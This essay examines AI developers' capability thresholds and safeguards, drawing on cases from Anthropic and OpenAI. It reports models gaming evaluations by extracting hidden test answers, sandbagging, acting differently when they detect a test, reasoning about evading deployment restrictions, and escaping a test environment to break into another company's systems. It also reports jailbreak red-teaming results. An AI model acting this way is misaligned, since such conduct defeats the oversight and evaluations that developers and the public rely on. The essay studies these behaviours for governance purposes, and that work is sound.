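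That judgement may well be right. Anthropic published examples of the model making serious errors for a researcher, such as inventing facts and rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. But readers cannot check an impression as they can check a score. If the impression was wrong, the model had crossed the threshold and Anthropic did not begin the measures it plans for that point, which now include central records of all critical development work and a published report with outside review. Anthropic would also not have applied its promises to delay, which cover only models that have crossed the threshold.

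Harder tests can still separate models that clear most of the old ones, as Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 both do. In one set of outside tests, models had to rediscover five insights from an unpublished machine-learning project. Mythos Preview found four and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find the four. Such tasks are expensive, however, and this one had clear goals and quick feedback, which much real research lacks. Mythos Preview also ran short of time, so even this test may have understated its ability.

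### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also spoil the measurement by cheating. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some tasks, the model extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the problem. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

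| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Suppose a framework required stronger security for any model with a horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below this threshold under the standard method but above it under either of the others. Whether the company had to strengthen security would therefore depend on the method, even though the model and its answers are the same in all three cases.

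None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is, because testers don't learn whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with engineering skill when it only found a loophole, although skill at finding loopholes is relevant to hacking and to escaping controls. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most useful for measuring a strong model. Anthropic also excludes runs in which its checks find cheating, so two respected testers would give different scores to identical behaviour.

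Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. METR did not consider that figure or the other two robust measurements. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, citing other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model did not reach even the High level.

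METR's inference is reasonable, but it reduces the value of outside testing. The benchmark scores came from the developer, and a trend is a poor guide to whether a particular model has departed from it, as two models had on AISI's cyber tests in April. METR also notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reports no interference with its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

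If 11.3 hours was a serious underestimate, the missing safeguards would be the security controls OpenAI requires at High or, in the extreme case, the halt to development it promises at Critical. A developer can reduce the problem by settling on its scoring rule before it sees any results and by repairing tasks that allow cheating. METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might help, though it does not estimate how much.

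#### How wide a margin would be enough?

Developers can also act well before the score reaches the threshold. The EU code of practice calls for safety margins in developers' decisions on acceptable risk, as Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) notes. A margin works whatever the cause of the error, as long as the error is smaller than the margin.

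The results so far suggest that the margin would have to be wide. The better scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's result on the speed-up task by a factor of about 2.2. A higher token limit raised AISI's estimates for the best models about sevenfold. Covering the range between METR's lowest and highest figures would take a 24-fold margin. With that margin, if ability doubled every 4.7 months, the company would have to act more than 21 months before a model appeared to reach the threshold. The threshold would then have little effect on the timing, and the company might as well build the safeguard straight away.

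Developers have also struggled to show that their evaluations leave the safety margin they promised. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between its evaluations and dangerous capabilities. In its review of the first year, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It relied on rough predictions instead, and considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving smoothly.

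### Models that recognise tests or hold back

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It matters because experiments show that models sometimes behave differently in the two. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to edit the written reasoning of the model o3 and count its covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the people overseeing it. Removing reasoning about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In a second comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

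This experiment tested behaviour, while a threshold usually concerns ability. Behaviour can still distort a measurement of ability, because a model that recognised a test of dangerous skills could deliberately underperform, often called sandbagging, and so avoid the restrictions that a high score would bring. The o3 result shows that a model's belief that it is being tested can change its behaviour, but does not show that the model hid any skill.

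Anthropic looked for signs of deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, in 1,000 records of Mythos Preview's dangerous-capability tests. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each record, and a researcher reviewed the 20 that it flagged. One showed possible sandbagging. The model had found an unfair way to get a near-perfect result but chose a worse result, apparently so that nobody would suspect it of cheating. Anthropic does not consider this a central example of sandbagging, because the model was not trying to seem less capable. In four other records, the model found a way to cheat, decided against it and submitted an honest answer with a lower score.

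One doubtful case in 1,000 is somewhat reassuring, but the grader could read only what the model wrote, and models don't write down everything that influences them. According to Apollo Research, Mythos Preview mentioned being in a test in 0.8 per cent of the cases that Anthropic examined, but Anthropic found signs of the same awareness in the model's internal activity in 6.5 per cent. If a model underperformed for reasons it never wrote down, the grader could take this for an honest mistake.

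Apollo Research therefore wants outside testers to have much deeper access. They could read the model's unedited reasoning, examine its internal activity, test versions with fewer restrictions, train the model further, and use the developer's own tools for suppressing evaluation awareness. Apollo Research has an interest in this, since it would be one of the testers, but its argument has good support. Sending a model questions and reading its answers could not have revealed the editing of o3's reasoning or the eightfold difference in Mythos Preview. Anthropic also used internal access to suppress signs of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and then saw some increase in certain kinds of bad behaviour.

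Further training is a second way to bring out a hidden skill. Barnett and Thiergart accept that it might work where people can supply examples of success, such as known software flaws. It can't teach a model to reveal a way of attacking systems that no human has thought of, because there are no examples to train on.

Even a fall in misbehaviour is hard to interpret. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents, since this suggested that the company would notice worse tendencies too. METR said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't show whether a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour, and that finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

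A model that underperformed on a hacking test would not trigger the safeguards meant to contain it. At OpenAI, for instance, a model that concealed its hacking skill would begin large-scale work inside the company without the protections against its own misbehaviour that the High level requires.

### Changes after the test

Companies sometimes test one version of a model and release another. Anthropic ran its specialist reviews and biology trials for Mythos Preview on an earlier version because they took so long. It then compared the two versions on automated tests and concluded that their relevant abilities were similar. This approach is practical, but it assumes that the automated tests can detect differences that would affect the results of the reviews and trials.

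After a model's release, new tools, better scaffolds and more spending on each task can make an old evaluation result outdated without any change to the weights, as Project Naptime's work on GPT-4 Turbo showed. People can also train the model further, and Barnett and Thiergart cite evidence that improvements made after the main training can let a model match much larger ones. The developer can repeat its tests when such techniques appear, as AISI recommends, but only if it knows about them.

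A larger change would come from models that learn while people use them. Developers now usually train a model, fix its weights, test it and then release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change with every correction from its users. Over six months, it learns about attacks by talking with security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It also learns that people who object to a refusal are usually honest, so it refuses less. Nobody has attacked the assistant, but the measurements of its ability and caution made before release are no longer accurate.

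The essay is an argument about a possible future rather than an experiment, and it says that frontier models do not yet learn this way on a large scale. It proposes limiting how far a model may drift from the version that passed its tests, with automatic retesting beyond that point. It also suggests recording what the model has learned and keeping safety behaviour separate from the parts that learn. None of these proposals is fully developed. Constant testing might create a further problem, because the model could learn from the tests how to pass them.

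A model that changes after testing can lack a filter or access limit for an ability it did not have, or did not show, when the company chose its safeguards. If the model learns during use, its trained refusals may weaken at the same time.

### A danger with no threshold

A test can reveal a dangerous ability for which the company's policy has no threshold. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic found could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them without human help. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, largely because of these skills. It gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive work.

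Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. The policy had never included a formal threshold for cyber ability. The October 2024 edition said that cyber operations "require significant investigation", according to the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report that cyber was still only under "active assessment" before the 2026 rewrite removed it without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think a cyber catastrophe unlikely.

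The rewrite took effect on 24 February, the same day that Anthropic's staff first received Mythos Preview. Six weeks later, the company withheld the model from the public because of its cyber abilities, a category the rewrite had removed from the policy. The timing does not prove a motive. Version 3.1, in force when Anthropic announced the model, had made only minor changes, and none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns cyber. Anthropic's separate compliance framework does define catastrophic risk to include a single incident that causes a billion dollars in damage, which a large cyberattack could do.

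Testers found a danger, managers took it seriously, and Anthropic gave up revenue without any rule forcing it to. Someone sceptical of fixed thresholds could fairly cite this as a success, and the company may even have acted faster than a committee debating the definition of a threshold. But the protection depended on what Anthropic's leaders chose to do that month. If they had released the model to everyone, they would have broken no promise in the policy, and outsiders would have had no stated standard to hold them to. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, sets High and Critical levels for cybersecurity and attaches requirements to each.

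The policy doesn't promise any of the usual safeguards (filters, access limits or security standards) for cyber ability. Anthropic has said that in future general releases with strong cyber skills it plans to block clearly prohibited uses, and many or most requests that could do serious harm, but no test result triggers this plan.

Adding a cyber threshold would address this danger but not those nobody has imagined. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators test only for abilities they think to look for, and that models learn from such varied data that they may develop abilities nobody expected. For instance, a language model trained partly on genetic data might identify a biological threat that human experts had overlooked. Evaluators are more likely to notice such an ability if they test models on real work without a particular threshold in mind. Anthropic had moved its cyber testing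 in that direction, from contest puzzles to real software, before it announced Mythos Preview.

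## What should happen when a threshold can be neither confirmed nor ruled out?

Tests can miss a dangerous ability, so a company may distrust a reassuring result even without proof of danger. Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded to this situation with precautionary activation, which means adopting safeguards because the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, even though it has not found that the model did. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and for GPT-6 Astra in August 2026.

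### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic runs two kinds of capability evaluation. If a model fails a "rule-out" test, testers can be confident that it is below the threshold. If it passes a "rule-in" test, it has probably crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests set a higher bar, and they are harder to run because they usually involve human participants. A model that passes a rule-out test but fails a rule-in test could be on either side of the threshold.

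In one Anthropic trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average. People who could also use Claude Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63 per cent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to 2.8 times and significant from 5 times. The result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the threshold. That caution is justified because the groups were small, and Anthropic reports a margin of 13 percentage points around each average. If both averages were wrong by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

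Other results were just as ambiguous. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic took a score below 50 per cent as ruling out the threshold and a score above 80 per cent as a sign that the model had crossed it. Claude Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one and 72 per cent on the other. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte found that the model substantially increased the risk at some steps towards a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

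Anthropic still had to judge what it could rule out. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, scored 55 and 63.5 per cent on the virology tasks, also between the two limits. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, because it had raised planning scores by a factor of only 1.7 and Deloitte's specialists thought it performed much like its predecessor. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under the existing ASL-2 protections.

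According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model, Claude Opus 4, whether or not tests had shown a need for them. It wanted the protections ready before they became necessary, and it expected to learn from faults in their first version.

At launch, filters blocked a narrow range of answers, only about biological weapons, and tighter security controls protected the model's weights. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further study showed that the model was below the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, acknowledged in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain the model posed severe bioweapon risks, but had not ruled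 them out. The policy then in force required the stronger protections in that case.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI reached a similar decision by a different argument for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its High threshold in biology. But its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of that threshold, and this one was slightly more capable. OpenAI reasoned that a series of small gains could take a model across the threshold even if no single gain looked important. A company that compares each model only with the one before could miss the crossing.

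The test results gave OpenAI reason to suspect that ChatGPT agent had reached the threshold, but did not prove it. The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about virology experiments, although all the models beat the human average of 40 per cent. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored highest of the models tested but below the 42 per cent that a typical scientist with a doctorate achieved. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required extensive searching of the scientific literature, and it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. In some of SecureBio's other tests, the agent began answering after one short step instead of searching at length, and its scores fell below o3's, so those tests may have understated its ability.

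Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience. But it also gave wrong details that could lead a semi-experienced attacker to waste months of work and thousands of dollars. In their view, the real threat was a resourceful novice who kept trying.

OpenAI released the agent with High-level safeguards. It trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed, practical help with biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Automated monitors checked all of the agent's traffic, and staff could ban users. The following month, OpenAI gave almost word for word the same reason for treating GPT-5's reasoning model as High. It took a similar precaution over cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

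Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that releasing ChatGPT agent without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation that also works on biological risks, agreed, and its *Risky Business* recommends OpenAI's decision to act without definitive evidence as an example for other developers.

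### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the only one of the three cases in which the company later confirmed its suspicion. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. It imposed restrictions even though, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out, the assessment was preliminary and OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

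| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position | What it restricted or paused |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical capability | Paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls; began monitoring all use of Astra with tools |
| 18 August | Unchanged | Many Astra workloads still paused; largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold |
| 28 August | Unchanged | Restarted the large run under new security requirements; still held back some smaller experiments |
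| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at launch |
| 3 September | Unchanged | Released Astra with protections against misuse and monitoring of its use of tools |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on the first day that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. Another delay that month did not come from doubt about the threshold. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, an incident that did not involve Astra. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security standards. It estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

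OpenAI then gathered much stronger evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. These results are very close to the wording of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

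OpenAI was able to go from doubt to a finding in 25 days because testers can let a model attack real software inside an isolated system, then report the flaws for repair. They cannot safely do the same with a biological weapon, so a company may stay unsure about a model's biological capabilities for much longer.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky, who has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025 and led the drafting of its 2026 policy, calls this state the "grey zone". The developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, but it cannot make a broadly convincing case that the risk is high. Writing in a personal capacity in February 2026, nine months after the release of Claude Opus 4, he said that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence of high risk in biology, despite considerable effort to find out, including a randomised trial.

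When Karnofsky and others first proposed if-then commitments, they imagined a single line. A developer would notice it early enough to avoid putting people at serious risk, and the evidence would by then be strong enough to win support for worldwide action. Karnofsky now considers this a mistake. The point early enough to avoid serious risk and the point at which the evidence is strong enough may be very far apart, and he expects developers to spend a long time between them.

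A developer that can neither confirm nor rule out that its model has crossed a threshold can install a filter without convincing anyone else that the danger is real. Pausing development is harder to justify. Karnofsky expects that rivals would carry on and that most people would see a false alarm. Under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause alone. He says this harmed its assessments by putting staff under enormous pressure to find otherwise, though he does not think they made unreasonable judgements. Karnofsky is defending a change that he led, but this part of his account is more believable because it reflects badly on his company.

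### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Better experiments might leave fewer thresholds unresolved. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The tasks imitated the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus.

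The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with the models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without the models (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with the models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters, but also with the models multiplying it by more than two and a half.

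The interval is so wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without the models and 40 per cent with them. Given the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results suggest that the models helped a little. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the group with models than in the group without. More people with models also grew cells successfully (68.8 per cent, against 55.3 per cent without), although chance could explain that difference. An analysis added after the trial pooled the tasks and estimated that the models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

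This trial does not settle whether Anthropic's ASL-3 decision was necessary. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 itself, and even the top of the interval is just below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, which could suggest that the decision was unnecessary. But Anthropic applied that limit to written plans, and the trial could understate the danger. Participants had 156 hours in all, about 15 per cent of what the novice in Karnofsky's example would have in six months of full-time work, and four in ten of those given models never showed them a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results as a worst-case estimate. The trial could also overstate the danger, because the researchers provided a working laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

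Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, had anticipated this outcome. They reviewed the biology tests of eight developers and doubted that even laboratory trials would fully settle the question. They also found some tests impossible to interpret from outside. In Anthropic's planning trial, for example, five times the control group's score would be 125 per cent, and Anthropic had not stated the highest possible score. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still considered Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out.

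### How much doubt is enough?

If proof may take years, a company needs a way to decide without it. A simple rule compares the expected cost of adding a safeguard with the expected cost of not adding one. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, and let L be the expected loss if it has and the company adds no safeguard. The safeguard costs C and prevents a share r of the loss.

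- Without the safeguard, the expected loss is pL.
- With the safeguard, the expected total is C + p(1 − r)L.

The second amount is smaller when prL is greater than C, so the company should activate the safeguard when:

p > C / (rL)

Suppose C = 10, L = 1,000 and r = 0.5, with C and L in the same unit. The cutoff is then 10/500, or 2 per cent. If the company puts the probability at 5 per cent, the expected loss is 50 without the safeguard and 10 + 25 = 35 with it. At 1 per cent, the expected loss is 10 without the safeguard and 10 + 5 = 15 with it.

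L already accounts for the chance that nobody attempts an attack. If an attack would do 100,000 in damage and the chance of one is 1 per cent, L is 1,000.

A 2 per cent cutoff may seem very low, but it depends on a cheap safeguard and a large loss. More expensive or less effective measures need stronger evidence. With L still at 1,000 and invented values for the rest, the cutoffs are:

| Measure | Cost C | Share of loss prevented r | Activate above |
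|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 10 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Filter that attackers often bypass | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Long pause in development | 400 | 0.8 | 50% |

A company that puts the probability at 5 per cent should therefore install the first filter and keep developing the model. This is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. Once the filter is running, the case for a pause is even weaker, because the filter has already cut the possible loss from 1,000 to 500, and a pause could prevent only 400 of that. Since the pause also costs 400, it would not be worthwhile at any probability.

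### What the rule leaves out

People disagree widely about the size of the loss, L. The cutoff for the first filter rises to 20 per cent if L is 100 instead of 1,000, and falls to 0.2 per cent if L is 10,000. If-then commitments let developers postpone this argument until a test shows a clear result, but developers have to settle it when the result is unclear.

The probability is also open to dispute, and the company that estimates it bears much of the burden of the safeguard but would suffer only a small part of the harm. Staff under the kind of pressure Karnofsky describes could easily persuade themselves that a 3 per cent probability was really 1.5 per cent. Anthropic's former rule left less room for this, since it required the company to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. But somebody still had to decide what "far enough" meant, as Claude Sonnet 4's middling virology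 scores show.

Legitimate users bear part of C, and a company may count its own lost sales more carefully than the work those users lose. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's second monitor on deliberately difficult biology conversations. The monitor caught 84 per cent of the dangerous content, but about 35 per cent of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI chose to accept these false alarms so that less dangerous content would get through. The proportion would be different in ordinary use, but some of the people blocked would be scientists working on vaccines or treatments.

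In cybersecurity, a filter can add to the harm it is meant to prevent, because it may block people who are repairing the flaws that attackers would use. OpenAI expected the checks on Astra to interrupt some defensive work, as well as some tasks with no obvious connection to security. Both companies offer exemptions to vetted users, which reduce the disruption but require the company to judge correctly whom it can trust.

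The formula also assumes that the decision is final and the threshold is a sharp line. But a company can switch a filter on, keep testing and switch it off later, so mistakes do less harm than they would with a permanent measure. And if danger grows in small steps, as OpenAI argued for ChatGPT agent, a model slightly below the threshold still poses some danger. Both points favour acting earlier than the formula implies, at least when the safeguard is easy to reverse.

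### The cost of repeated alarms

A company that follows this rule will raise many false alarms. If it activates safeguards when the probability that a model has crossed the threshold is exactly 2 per cent, the model will not have crossed it in 49 cases out of 50. If it activates them at 5 per cent, there is still about a 60 per cent chance that none of ten models has crossed, assuming that the cases are independent. A long run of unnecessary activations would not show that the company had decided badly, but the public might well think so.

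Critics of precautionary activation can argue that people will stop listening to warnings. OpenAI said explicitly that it lacked definitive evidence about ChatGPT agent. Five days later, Semafor ran the headline *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), although the article said only that the model "might" do so. A reader who saw that headline in July, heard the same about GPT-5 in August and then noticed no attack could reasonably pay less attention to the next warning.

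The rule can include this cost. Suppose each alarm about a model that has not crossed the threshold costs K in lost credibility. The company should then act when:

p > (C + K) / (rL + K)

If K is 20 and the other values stay the same, the cutoff rises from 2 per cent to 30/520, or about 5.8 per cent. A company that put the probability at 5 per cent would no longer add the filter.

However, the loss of credibility comes mainly from the warning, and the filter protects people without it. A company can switch on a filter and state plainly how likely it thinks the danger is, why it can't be sure and what evidence would lead it to remove the filter. It should still publish the decision, because outsiders can't check it otherwise. The objection is much stronger against a measure that works only if other people respond, such as a pause intended to persuade governments to act. The evidence for the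 objection is limited so far, consisting mainly of headlines and Karnofsky's prediction of how people would react.

Companies can protect their credibility by showing that they don't raise the alarm about every model. Anthropic ruled out the threshold for Claude Sonnet 4 when it could not do so for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI was at first unsure about Astra but later reached a definite finding. In biology, however, Anthropic still found it hard, almost a year after Claude Opus 4, to be confident whether the far more capable Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold for known weapons. If a company expects to give the same uncertain answer for every new model, it would do better to make the filter a standing protection and issue warnings only when it has new evidence.

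## Do companies adopt the promised safeguards when a trigger fires?

Developers do sometimes respond to a trigger. Anthropic and OpenAI both added protections in 2025 before they had proof of danger. The record is weaker when the promised measure would slow the company's work, although OpenAI did pause much of its work on Astra in August 2026.

### How Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards

The best evidence for if-then commitments is Anthropic's filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It uses classifiers, separate AI models that check what users ask and what the main model answers. Anthropic began developing them well before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, because it knew its policy would eventually require strong resistance to jailbreaks.

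Anthropic published tests of the classifiers in early 2025. Invited attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the protections on nearly every forbidden question. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests. A revised version cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used about 24 per cent more computing power. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration. Four people got through all eight levels within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The classifiers made misuse much harder, but a skilled and persistent attacker could still succeed.

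Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something very like its Responsible Scaling Policy. Inventing the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to build them into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should get exemptions, and made sure partner companies offering the model ran the same filters. These people worked in different departments, had other priorities and disagreed about what was dangerous. Because Anthropic had publicly stated the goal, the Responsible Scaling Officer could hold them all to it.

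Anthropic also wrote a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says it showed staff where the protections were weakest. When someone later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues would point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next update.

This is one insider's account, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. But Karnofsky is unsure whether the filter deserved all the effort it received, so he is not simply praising his employer.

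Karnofsky calls the commitment's effect on security mixed. The commitment led Anthropic to expand its security work and concentrate on a few measures, above all limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which slow the theft of files as large as a model's weights. He considers these limits a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

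Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought the company had to stop even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard even without the data limits. Anthropic could therefore truthfully report meeting the standard while some of its staff believed it had promised much more.

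### GPT-5.3-Codex

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it expected its models to cross the High threshold in cybersecurity "in the near future". Its first High model in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass all three of the company's cyber tests. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, for example, while its predecessor completed eight. OpenAI had no definitive evidence of High capability, but treated the model as High because it could not rule it out.

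#### Protections against outside users

OpenAI did add safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, restricted or banned suspicious accounts, and asked frequent users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity.

The monitor had weaknesses. On deliberately difficult examples, it caught 78 per cent of dangerous requests and 89 per cent of dangerous answers. OpenAI recruited attackers, who spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six complete ones. AISI developed one in about ten hours. It worked on 78 per cent of a set of forbidden requests when the testers could try each request up to 200 times.

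OpenAI still judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It argued that jailbreaks would be hard to discover, that users who found one would face monitoring, and that it could quickly fix any that became public. AISI's ten hours of work casts doubt on the claim that jailbreaks would be hard to discover. However, OpenAI did adopt the safeguards it had promised against misuse, even if they were imperfect.

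#### The missing internal safeguards

OpenAI's framework also calls for protection against misbehaviour by a High cyber model itself before the company uses it internally at large scale. Such a model might try to copy itself out of OpenAI's systems or sabotage research. OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model, but the monitoring ran separately from the work and could not stop a harmful action as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring fell short of what an internal Safeguards Report would require.

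The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes OpenAI as saying it was "confident in our compliance". The company said that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said its tests and experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

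Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he did not find the wording ambiguous. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

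OpenAI's defence is weak even if it did intend the narrower rule. It had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Its system card describes attack exercises that suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government tester saw the model make progress over tens of hours. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because nobody had demonstrated it. If OpenAI had applied the same caution to autonomy, it would have needed the internal safeguards.

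In OpenAI's favour, it disclosed the shortcomings of its monitoring and reported no evidence that the model was inclined to escape or sabotage research. Apollo Research found low rates of deceptive behaviour, though the model occasionally underperformed on purpose and sometimes reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. The California attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, so the claim that OpenAI broke the law is still an allegation. But OpenAI itself reported that the stronger internal safeguards were not in place.

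The same safeguards came into question again that July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asking where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had reached its Critical level, and promised a technical report after a review. The breach shows how little time OpenAI had to build the internal safeguards after deciding in February that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need them, though it doesn't prove that they should have applied to that model.

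### The cost of a positive finding

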